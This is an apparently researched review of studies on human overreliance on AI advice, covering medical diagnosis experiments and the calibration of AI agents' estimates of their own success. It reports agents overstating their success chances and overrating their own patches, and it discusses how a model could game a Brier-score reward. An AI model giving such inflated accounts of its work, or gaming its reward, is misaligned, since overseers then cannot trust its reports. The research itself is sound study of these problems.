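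In a second experiment, 100 students, in five groups of 20, each attempted ten hard puzzles. One group had no AI, and the others had AI answers that were right on six of the ten. Students who saw text explanations accepted 84.2% of the right answers, but when the AI was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 16.2% of the time. For students who saw the AI's probability for each option, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The two groups also had different AI models and separately chosen sets of puzzles, so the display may not have caused the differences.

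Explanations did much better in a third experiment, which used law-school admission questions. The 80 students, 20 for each display, saw answers from ChatGPT-5 that were right on six of ten questions.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
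| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, and they were the only group to exceed the AI's own 60% accuracy. This result needs to be replicated. Each group faced only 80 wrong recommendations in total, and students with explanations corrected 38 of them, compared with 22 for students who saw the answer alone. The paper also reports the same test statistic for corrections and for accuracy. One of the two is almost certainly a misprint, so it is unclear whether the difference in corrections is statistically significant.

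Text may have worked better here because the questions were also text. To use a written explanation of a visual puzzle, people have to match each phrase to part of a picture, much as they had to trace written directions through a maze. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason, but they note that the experiments also differed in the AI model and the quality of its explanations.

The content of the explanations may also have mattered. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to explain how each of the four options related to the question, so students could probably compare the recommended option with the others. Fok and Weld make a similar argument using a maze in which people must find the nearest of three exits. They predict that showing a path to the recommended exit shouldn't help much, but showing the shortest paths to all three should.

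The expert explanations came from the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which a researcher had written an argument for each option, including the wrong ones. A well-made argument for a wrong answer is unlikely to expose the error, which may be why those explanations helped less.

### Which account fits better

The effort and verification accounts both fit most of these results, because an explanation that allows verification usually works by making the check easier. The result for the written maze directions fits the effort account better, since the directions allowed full verification and still didn't reduce overreliance. The effect of the bonus also favours the effort account, since paying people more changed their decisions while the explanations stayed the same. Fok and Weld accept that verification comes in degrees and that the effort it takes matters, so they can explain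 the result for the written directions, but they say little about rewards.

The effort account therefore fits the evidence better, provided we add that some checks are impossible no matter how hard people try. A larger bonus would probably not have helped the nine people who saw the income bars, because the bars don't show what a stranger earned. A designer could first ask whether an explanation allows any useful check, and then compare how long the check takes with how long it takes to do the task alone.

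Neither account explains why explanations sometimes increase overreliance. If people ignored explanations that weren't worth checking, they would behave as though they had seen only the answer, as people with the written maze directions did. But explanations increased acceptance of wrong answers on the beer reviews and in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. So explanations can persuade people who don't check them, and a fluent paragraph is probably more persuasive than written maze directions.

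An AI system can also explain why it is uncertain instead of why it gave its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes work on explaining the sources of uncertainty in automated fact-checking, along with a user study of how people use evidence and explanations to check a system's verdicts. Both suggest that such an explanation should give readers something specific to check. For example, links to two documents that give different dates for the same event let readers check the conflict by comparing two sentences, which they can't do if the system only says "the evidence is mixed." To find out whether this helps, researchers would need to count how many right and wrong verdicts people accept, because people's own reports of how much they rely on a system only loosely match their decisions.

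## Do trained professionals respond differently?

Most participants in the experiments so far knew little that could help them judge an AI's recommendation. Doctors know more, so they should notice the AI's errors more easily. Most research on professionals has been in medicine, where experienced specialists do seem to resist wrong advice better than beginners, though many specialists still follow it. It is much less clear whether showing them the AI's confidence helps, because researchers have mostly measured trust, speed and overall accuracy, and rarely how many of the AI's errors doctors catch.

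### How often doctors follow wrong advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was wrong in two cases, chosen at random for each participant, and right in the other six. The researchers showed no confidence scores and told some participants that the advice came from an AI, although human experts had written all of it.

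| Result on the two cases with wrong advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Both diagnoses wrong | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| One right, one wrong | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Both diagnoses right | 28.3% | 17.3% |

These shares imply that radiologists correctly diagnosed about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38%. With right advice, the figures were about 90% and 75%.

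Gaube and colleagues call the people in the first row, who got both cases wrong, susceptible to wrong advice. But two cases per person are too few to tell who is susceptible. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of getting each case wrong, 25% would get both wrong by chance, which is close to the observed 27.5%. For the other physicians, the same calculation gives 39%, against an observed 41.7%. So the results don't show that a susceptible minority exists, and wrong advice may be a risk for nearly everyone. This would also explain why none of the personal characteristics the researchers recorded, such as years of experience, predicted who was susceptible.

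Some of these errors would have happened without any advice, but the experiment had no group working alone to show how many. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) gives some idea. When doctors could see a wrong AI suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden from them, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference isn't statistically significant. Even if it is real, doctors would probably have made most of the matching errors anyway, so counting every match as overreliance would greatly exaggerate the AI's influence.

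Radiologists in the X-ray experiment rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses, so their stated scepticism did not protect them from bad advice. Physicians were less confident in their diagnoses when the diagnoses were wrong, and Gaube and colleagues suggest that a tool that displayed its uncertainty might help most in such cases.

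### What experience changes

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the AI's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The table gives the share of cases that readers judged correctly.

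| Readers' experience | Mammograms, right suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Same scans, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Even very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The brain scans are better evidence of how experience works. The three groups read them about equally well without AI, so the most experienced readers probably just gave the false findings less weight. But each group appears to have had only three readers, and three other experts might have behaved differently.

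*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals who used AI, published up to May 2025. Ten of the studies examined how expertise affects people's use of the AI's advice. Experts followed it less often in five, and the other five found no clear relation. AI help improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, helped non-experts more in six, and helped experts more in two.

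Jackson and colleagues attribute this to experts trusting AI less in general. Their lower trust protects them from wrong advice but also makes them reject correct advice that contradicts their own first judgement. Whether this caution improves their decisions depends on how accurate they are compared with the AI, as it did for the people who worked with weak and strong image classifiers.

### Showing doctors the AI's doubts

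Only two of the 45 studies tested what happens when doctors can see how certain the AI is. In one, on heart traces, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but doctors did worse when the AI appeared highly certain. The other, *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024), was an experiment with 220 physicians that varied the AI's confidence, the type of explanation and whether the advice was right. It found no evidence that the AI's confidence affected how sure physicians felt or how useful they thought the AI was. According to Jackson and colleagues, explanations helped experts when the AI was unsure but did not help non-experts.

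A smaller experiment found clearer effects on attitudes. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They classified ten images alone, ten with the AI's answer, and then three more sets of ten with both the answer and the AI's probability for each diagnosis. The last two sets also marked the suspected tumour. The AI was right 81% of the time. The researchers counted its confidence as low whenever its highest probability was below 90%, so 88% counted as low.

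| Compared with the AI's answer alone | Confidence below 90% | Confidence of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (five-point scale) | −0.16 | +0.10, not significant |
| Agreement (five-point scale) | −0.19 | +0.11, not significant |
| Time per image | about 50% longer | no clear change |

Clinicians became more cautious when the AI was less sure, as a designer would want, but the score may not have caused all of this caution. Images on which an AI is unsure are probably harder for people too, and clinicians might have hesitated over them without seeing any score. The researchers couldn't check this by comparing similar images with and without scores, because they didn't record the AI's confidence for the images shown without them. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have affected their responses.

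Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high confidence led to overreliance, because accuracy fell when the AI was confident. Their figures don't support this. They report a fall of 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points with low confidence (p = 0.675). For both results to be right, the second estimate would have to be about 30 times less precise than the first, although the same people judged the same sets of images. Either the two falls or the two p-values were probably swapped, since correcting either swap would make the estimates about equally precise. If the falls were swapped, accuracy fell by 8.7 points when the AI was confident. If the p-values were swapped, it fell by that much when the AI was unsure, which would be unsurprising because an AI is usually wrong more often when it is unsure. The paper also doesn't report accuracy separately for right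 and wrong recommendations, which is needed to support a claim about overreliance.

In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations with no, moderate or large amounts of information about uncertainty. Both the moderate and large amounts gave participants a more accurate idea of how the system worked and improved their cognitive load, the mental effort of using it. These two changes were statistically linked to more appropriate reliance.

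Jaki and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of information is best. This is plausible, since busy doctors have limited attention, but the reason they give is weak. They say the moderate amount made the system seem more transparent and the large amount didn't, but their own analysis found that perceived transparency had no significant role in reliance. The analysis also can't prove that understanding the system better improved reliance, because the researchers assigned people to displays and not to levels of understanding. People who understood the system better may simply have been more careful.

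### Faster and more trusting

Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, tested a coloured map that shows physicians where an AI is uncertain. The AI outlines infected tissue on MRI scans of the spine, which surgeons use to plan operations. To estimate its uncertainty, the software runs many times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the results vary. The map colours the areas where they vary most. Nine physicians each reviewed 30 scans with the AI's outline, 15 of them also with the map.

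| Average per review | Outline only | Outline and uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's outline (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

Duan and colleagues present this as a benefit, but they didn't report whether physicians caught more errors or fewer. The AI had clearly failed on five of the 30 scans, and the map highlighted the faulty region on four of those. This is evidence of the map's accuracy, but not of whether anyone noticed the highlighted region or would have corrected the outline.

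Without that information, we can't tell whether the map helped. It may have let physicians skip the safe parts of a scan and concentrate on the doubtful ones, which would save time without making their reviews less accurate. Or it may have reassured them, so that they looked less carefully everywhere. The quality ratings give some reason to worry, because physicians rated outlines as better when they saw the map, even though the map doesn't change the outline. A useful map should have raised ratings for good outlines and lowered them for bad ones, but the researchers report only the average.

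The map also misses some bad outlines. Duan and colleagues counted an outline as unreliable if it overlapped too little with a radiologist's. On 50 scans from other hospitals, a warning threshold based on average uncertainty caught 84% of the unreliable outlines, and about 10% of the outlines that got no warning were unreliable. At these rates, about 37 of every 100 outlines would be unreliable, and about six of those would get no warning. If physicians hurry past scans without a warning, they are most likely to miss these six errors. Duan and colleagues suggest sending scans without a warning straight to automated measurement and surgical planning, in which case physicians would not check those outlines at all.

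Trust rose most among junior doctors, by 0.9 points, and least among the most senior, by 0.4. Each level had only three doctors, and Duan and colleagues warn that individual differences could explain the pattern. If the pattern is real, the map raised trust most among the doctors who are probably least able to spot a bad outline themselves.

### Explanations and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty AI. The explanations were images showing what had influenced the AI. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, 226 received explanations and 231 did not. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with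 acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

With an ordinary AI model and explanations, clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI. With a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce this drop. This fits the verification account. Medical training might have helped these clinicians notice when the model relied on the wrong features, but it generally didn't.

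*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment by the same team, in which 222 physicians received diagnostic advice that was always right. Marking the relevant area on the image raised accuracy by 5.7% among physicians in internal and emergency medicine. The increase among radiologists was 3.4%, which was not statistically significant. The two figures are too close to establish a difference between radiologists and the other physicians. Because the advice was never wrong, the experiment could only detect a fall in underreliance.

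Explanations can also make professionals trust an AI less. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek et al., 2024), 20 radiologists assessed seven CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer, first alone and then with AI. Everyone saw the AI's confidence, and half also saw a list of each nodule's features, such as its size and outline. Trust fell in the group that saw the features. Some radiologists had noticed that the AI gave different predictions for nodules with similar features, and could not see why. Their doubts may have been justified, but seeing the features did not significantly affect how often radiologists changed their assessments.

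With AI, radiologists gave the right follow-up advice in 100 of 140 assessments, compared with 94 without it. Most of their changes were toward more nodules, a higher chance of cancer and earlier follow-up. All seven scans came from patients with lung cancer, so the experiment couldn't measure how much unnecessary alarm the AI would cause among healthy patients.

The confidence labels in this study could also easily mislead. "High confidence" that a nodule was malignant meant a 38% chance that it was, and "low confidence" meant 25%. A low threshold for flagging a nodule makes sense when a missed cancer is much worse than an extra scan, but a doctor who saw only the word "high" would probably think the AI was more likely right than wrong. The radiologists also saw the percentages, and because both groups had the same display, the experiment can't show how they interpreted it.

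### How far the results apply to real clinics

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies. Two took place in real clinical work, and 12 used a simulated AI. Thirteen analysed right and wrong advice separately, and only two measured how often professionals agreed with wrong advice. The review excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants, so the breast-ultrasound, spinal MRI and lung-nodule experiments would have been too small to qualify.

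Simulated cases probably make overreliance look worse than it is. A doctor in a hospital can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, while a participant often has one image and a few lines of text. In discussing its own experiment, *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) notes that clinicians usually have a patient's history and other information besides the AI's classification. On the other hand, participants can usually work without interruptions, and those who know they are in a study of AI may watch for its mistakes. Both would make overreliance look smaller.

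Researchers also make the AI wrong more often than a hospital would tolerate. The suggestions were wrong in a quarter of the cases in the first X-ray experiment and in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. This inflates the number of accepted errors. If doctors accept half of all wrong recommendations, an AI that is wrong 30% of the time leads to 15 accepted errors per 100 cases, and one that is wrong 5% of the time leads to 2.5. But when errors are rare, doctors have less reason to look for them and may accept a larger share. If that share rose from 50% to 70%, the more accurate AI would lead to 3.5 accepted errors per 100 cases.

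High error rates in an experiment also make any display that increases caution look more helpful than it would be with a more accurate AI. Hedges on medical answers could likewise lower accuracy if the AI were right more often. A display that improved accuracy in an experiment where a third of the advice was wrong could reduce it in a clinic where one recommendation in 20 is wrong.

No patient comes to harm in these experiments, so participants have less reason to check carefully, which would exaggerate overreliance. They also have less to lose by rejecting the AI's advice. In practice, a doctor who wrongly overrules an AI may have to justify that decision to a hospital or a court, which could make doctors more compliant at work than in experiments. I don't think anyone can say yet which effect is larger.

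In a study of nine or 20 doctors, an effect usually has to look large to be statistically significant. The significant effects, which get the attention, therefore tend to be overestimates, even though a small sample doesn't in itself favour one answer. A finding of no difference, for example between experts and beginners, may only mean that the study was too small to detect one.

Short experiments also miss changes over time. Only one of the 45 studies looked at how people's use of the AI changed, and none told participants how well they were doing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), the AI gradually became less reliable while 48 participants worked with it. Afterwards, only six mentioned this unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Average trust had fallen slightly, from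 3.40 to 3.03, so people may have reacted without realising why. In a hospital, an AI could decline over months, which would be even harder to notice.

The few results from real clinics suggest that the main problem there may instead be clinicians rejecting too much of the AI's advice. Jackson and colleagues cite a trial on preventing blood clots in hospitalised children and a study of triage in emergency departments. Clinicians rejected the AI's recommendations when these conflicted with their own first judgement, and patients did no better as a result. Where that happens, showing doctors more of the AI's uncertainty would give them another reason to ignore it. To help, a display would have to persuade them to accept more of the AI's correct recommendations.

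## Can AI systems estimate the chance that their own plan will fail?

So far, AI agents have mostly been bad at estimating their chance of failure. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, editing code and running tests. When researchers ask an agent for the probability that its whole task or plan will succeed, its estimate is usually much too high. On software tasks, its estimates also barely help distinguish work that will succeed from work that will fail. Training can bring the average estimate down to about the right level, but it does less to help an agent tell a good attempt from a bad one.

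### From one answer to twenty steps

A confidence score covers a single recommendation. A success estimate has to cover every step between the request and the finished work, and small risks add up. If a plan has 20 steps and each succeeds 97% of the time, the whole plan succeeds

0.97^20 = 0.54

or 54% of the time, as long as failures are independent and nobody repairs them. The result depends heavily on the figure for a single step. At 99% per step the plan succeeds 82% of the time, and at 95% only 36%. An agent that assumes 99% when the truth is 97% is therefore only two points too optimistic about each step, but about 27 points too optimistic about the plan.

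Failures are often not independent, because one misread instruction can spoil ten steps. If each step of a 20-step plan succeeds in 97% of runs, the whole plan could succeed anywhere from 40% to 97% of the time. The rate is 97% if all the failures fall in the same runs, and 40% if each step spoils a different 3% of runs. Multiplying the steps' success rates is still valid for dependent steps if each rate is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. A success rate averaged over all runs, including those already off course, can't be used instead.

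An agent can improve its odds by repairing failed steps. If it notices and fixes half of them, its effective success rate is 98.5% per step and it completes the plan 74% of the time. But it has to notice the failures, and trying again doesn't help when a task is too hard for it. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had a small language model, Tmax-9B, attempt 100 command-line tasks 32 times each. It succeeded in 55.1% of attempts and solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once. If every attempt had had an independent 55.1% chance of success, the model would almost certainly have solved every task at least once, so the failures must have fallen mostly on particular tasks.

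Successful attempts were also hard to identify. Another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 85.0% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. When GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, picked the most promising attempt for each task, its pick was successful on 64.6% of the tasks, compared with 42.0% for a random pick. So to estimate its chance of success, an agent has to predict both how often it will make mistakes and how well it will catch them.

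### One hundred software tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested success estimates on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and automatic tests decided whether they had succeeded. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, this agent could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run anything. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished code change, or patch.

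| Model | Actual success | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | After, when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

(For the estimates before the work and those after a search for bugs, the table adds the reported overconfidence to the actual success rate.)

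All of these averages are far too high. Gemini gave nearly every task a 99% chance beforehand, so its estimates don't help anyone decide which tasks to delegate. The errors were also mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. Since people seldom notice when a confidence score is too high, someone who relied on such reviews would probably accept a lot of broken code.

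Estimates made before starting the work were slightly better at separating success from failure than reviews of the finished patch, although the reviewers had more information. Discrimination, where guessing scores 0.5, was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude. None of these differences is significant. For GPT, the 95% intervals run from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, so its reviews may have been no better than guessing.

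Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. In one case, the task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because success depended on knowing the exact name of an option in another program. The reviewer found the patch's logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

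In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A second opinion from another model therefore wouldn't have solved the problem. In a small comparison, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher, and both overrated their own and each other's patches, so favouritism doesn't explain the overconfidence.

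Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the work, the models' estimates of their chance of success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. The estimates fell about as much on tasks that went on to succeed as on tasks that failed, so the drop is weak evidence of growing awareness of trouble. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points), and a supervisor who stopped work whenever they fell sharply would have stopped many good runs. Gemini was a partial exception, since its discrimination, or how well its estimates separated successes from failures, rose from 0.49 to 0.64 over the same period.

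### Does looking for bugs add information?

The last column of the table comes from a different instruction. Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to search for flaws before giving an estimate, instead of asking it whether the patch was correct. This sometimes worked very well. One patch that failed, written for a library website, added an identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary review gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The agent that looked for bugs found that another part of the program would leave the new field out of its output anyway, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

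But estimates can become better calibrated without getting better at distinguishing good patches from bad ones. When only a quarter or a third of the work succeeds, subtracting 15 points from every estimate would also improve calibration. To test whether looking for bugs did more than lower every estimate, Kaddour and colleagues measured how far the estimate for each patch fell. If the search finds real faults, estimates should fall further for bad patches than for good ones.

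| Model | Average fall, successful patches | Average fall, failed patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the instruction to search for bugs seems only to have lowered its estimates. Rescaling its ordinary estimates to fit the actual results worked much better, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the search. Showing 35% on every task would do nearly as well as rescaling. For Gemini and Claude, the search may have added real information. Their discrimination rose from 0.51 to 0.57 and from 0.55 to 0.64 respectively, but neither result is firm because they had only 22 and 27 successful patches. The search also roughly doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

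*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same general pattern with other methods. Agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking cases but consistently too high, so developers need to recalibrate it before anyone reads it as a probability.

### Experience, progress and newer models

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether AI agents make better estimates after seeing themselves fail. The models were somewhat older, with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the newest. The researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model could complete about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average.

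All the models remained overconfident after seeing their own failures, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models' choices were consistent with their estimates, which suggests that the main problem was the estimates. With these stakes, an agent that estimates a 73% chance of success when the real chance is 35% would calculate an average gain of 46 cents per contract but actually lose an average of 30 cents.

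In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every action on 499 longer software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. In the later experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence fell instead. The difference may come from the setup, because Barkan and colleagues' models rated their own work as they did it, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent look for signs of confusion.

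A more basic reason early estimates may be unreliable is that agents change their plans, and confidence in a line of search they later drop is a poor guide to the final answer. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard research questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. (This is not the Li who led the city-photograph study.) Halfway through, no measure of uncertainty had an average discrimination above 0.60. At the final step, the discrimination of stated confidence reached 0.85. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included an explicit change of direction, and runs averaged 8.5 changes.

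The 0.85 figure is much better than any result in the SWE-bench Pro experiment. One plausible reason is that an agent that finds a web page matching every clue has nearly checked its answer, while a patch can look complete and still fail in a case nobody considered. The research agents also rated their own runs and had the whole search to draw on, while the code reviewers saw only the result. For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than intervening midway.

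There is less evidence on newer models. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) ran a preliminary study in which agents rebuilt computer programs from scratch and then scored their own work from 0 to 100. These scores estimate quality, so a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of success. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overrated their work by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its results, while Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated its own. However, Opus 5's programs passed 96.8% of the tests on the first try, so it had almost no room to overestimate.

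The same problem affects any comparison of overconfidence between models or sets of tasks. In the experiments by Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 overestimated its chances of success by only 13 to 15 points, but it succeeded in 62% to 73% of its attempts. The two small models overestimated their chances by 22 to 41 points. All three models lowered their estimates on the harder of two sets of tasks, but by less than their success rates fell, so their overconfidence grew. A model can therefore look better calibrated simply because it succeeds often enough to match its high estimates, and it may become overconfident again on harder tasks.

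### A score that rewards honest estimates

To train or compare forecasters, researchers need a score that makes the true probability the best thing to state. The Brier score does this. It is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. If the real chance of success is p, the average cost of stating q is

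p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part of the right-hand side is the penalty due to chance, which no forecaster can avoid. The second part is zero only when q equals p. If the real chance is 35%, stating 35% gives an average penalty of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Stating 73% adds (0.73 − 0.35)² = 0.144, for a total of 0.372.

This argument depends on squaring the difference. Suppose the penalty were instead the plain difference between the stated probability and the outcome. For an event with a 35% chance, the average penalty would be 0.455 for stating 35% but only 0.35 for stating 0%. A forecaster would then do best to round every estimate to 0% or 100%, whichever is closer.

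A useful minimum standard is the Brier score that anyone who knows the average success rate could get by stating it every time. For GPT-5.2-Codex, that score would have been 0.2275. The model's own estimates were worse, scoring 0.33 before the work and 0.40 when it reviewed finished patches. None of the three models beat this standard before or after the work, with or without the search for bugs. GLM-5.2 came close on the easier set of command-line tasks, scoring 0.21 against a standard of 0.198.

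### Training with the score

Much of the training behind current reasoning models rewards only right answers, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence along with each answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (stated confidence − outcome)²

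Using the Brier score alone would be risky because a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. The combined reward removes this incentive. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's real chance of being right. An answer with a 35% chance gets an average reward of about 0.12, compared with zero for an absurd answer.

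Damani and colleagues also show that some scores with the honesty property are unsuitable. A logarithmic score penalizes confident errors without limit. Combined with the reward for a right answer, it would give the honest 35% answer an average of −0.30, so the absurd answer with 0% confidence would score higher.

Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Ordinary training produced 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error of 0.37. Training with the combined reward cut the error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy only slightly, to 62.1%.

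On six other sets of questions, covering subjects such as trivia, science and maths, the error was 0.21, much lower than the 0.46 after ordinary training. Confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 percentage points on average. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on unfamiliar tasks is often high and that the model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

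The proof shows which estimates earn the most reward during training, but no reward corrects a model's estimates on tasks it never practised. An agent trained on tasks it completes 20% of the time could become well calibrated by stating about 20% for every task. If it kept doing this on new tasks, it would be underconfident by 60 percentage points on tasks it completes 80% of the time and overconfident by 20 points on tasks it never completes. Developers can discover such errors only by collecting results on the new tasks.

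Damani and colleagues trained the model to rate single answers. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, extended the idea to multi-step tasks. At each step, the agent states the chance that the whole attempt will succeed, and the training rewards it according to how the attempt ends. In the main live experiment, Hathidara used four versions of the reward to train a Qwen2.5-7B agent on household chores in a text-based simulation. The agent made several attempts at each task.

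Before training, the agent's average confidence was 47.5%, but only 5.7% of its steps were in successful attempts. About 20% of attempts succeeded, so the failed ones must have been much longer. Training lowered average confidence to 8–16% and cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.05–0.12, without reducing task success. As Hathidara points out, much of this improvement comes from learning the average success rate. The trained agents had Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054, and stating 5.7% confidence at every step would have scored 0.054.

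In the first three steps, discrimination rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. But when Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, to remove differences in difficulty, there was no detectable improvement. The agents had learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail, but showed no clear improvement at recognising which attempts were going wrong. Their estimates could help someone decide which tasks to give them, but not which of several attempts at one task to accept.

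In a second simulation, a text adventure, training did help separate good attempts from bad ones during the first three steps, but the advantage disappeared over the full attempt. Hathidara trained separately for each environment, so these results don't show how reliable an agent's estimates would be in a kind of task it had not practised.

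## How should an AI plan state its own risk?

Someone often has to approve an AI agent's plan before the agent carries it out. That person may learn little from reading the plan, because plans that fail can look as sensible as plans that succeed. A useful risk statement includes what the plan leaves out, especially how often similar plans have failed, how much damage a failure would do, and what to check before any irreversible step.

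### How people review plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an AI agent on six simulated everyday tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than current ones. For each task, it wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, without stating its chance of success. Some people could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and some neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

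The table shows the results for the 63 people who could change nothing. The trust figures come from the paper's calibration scores.

| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan (1 to 5) | People who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
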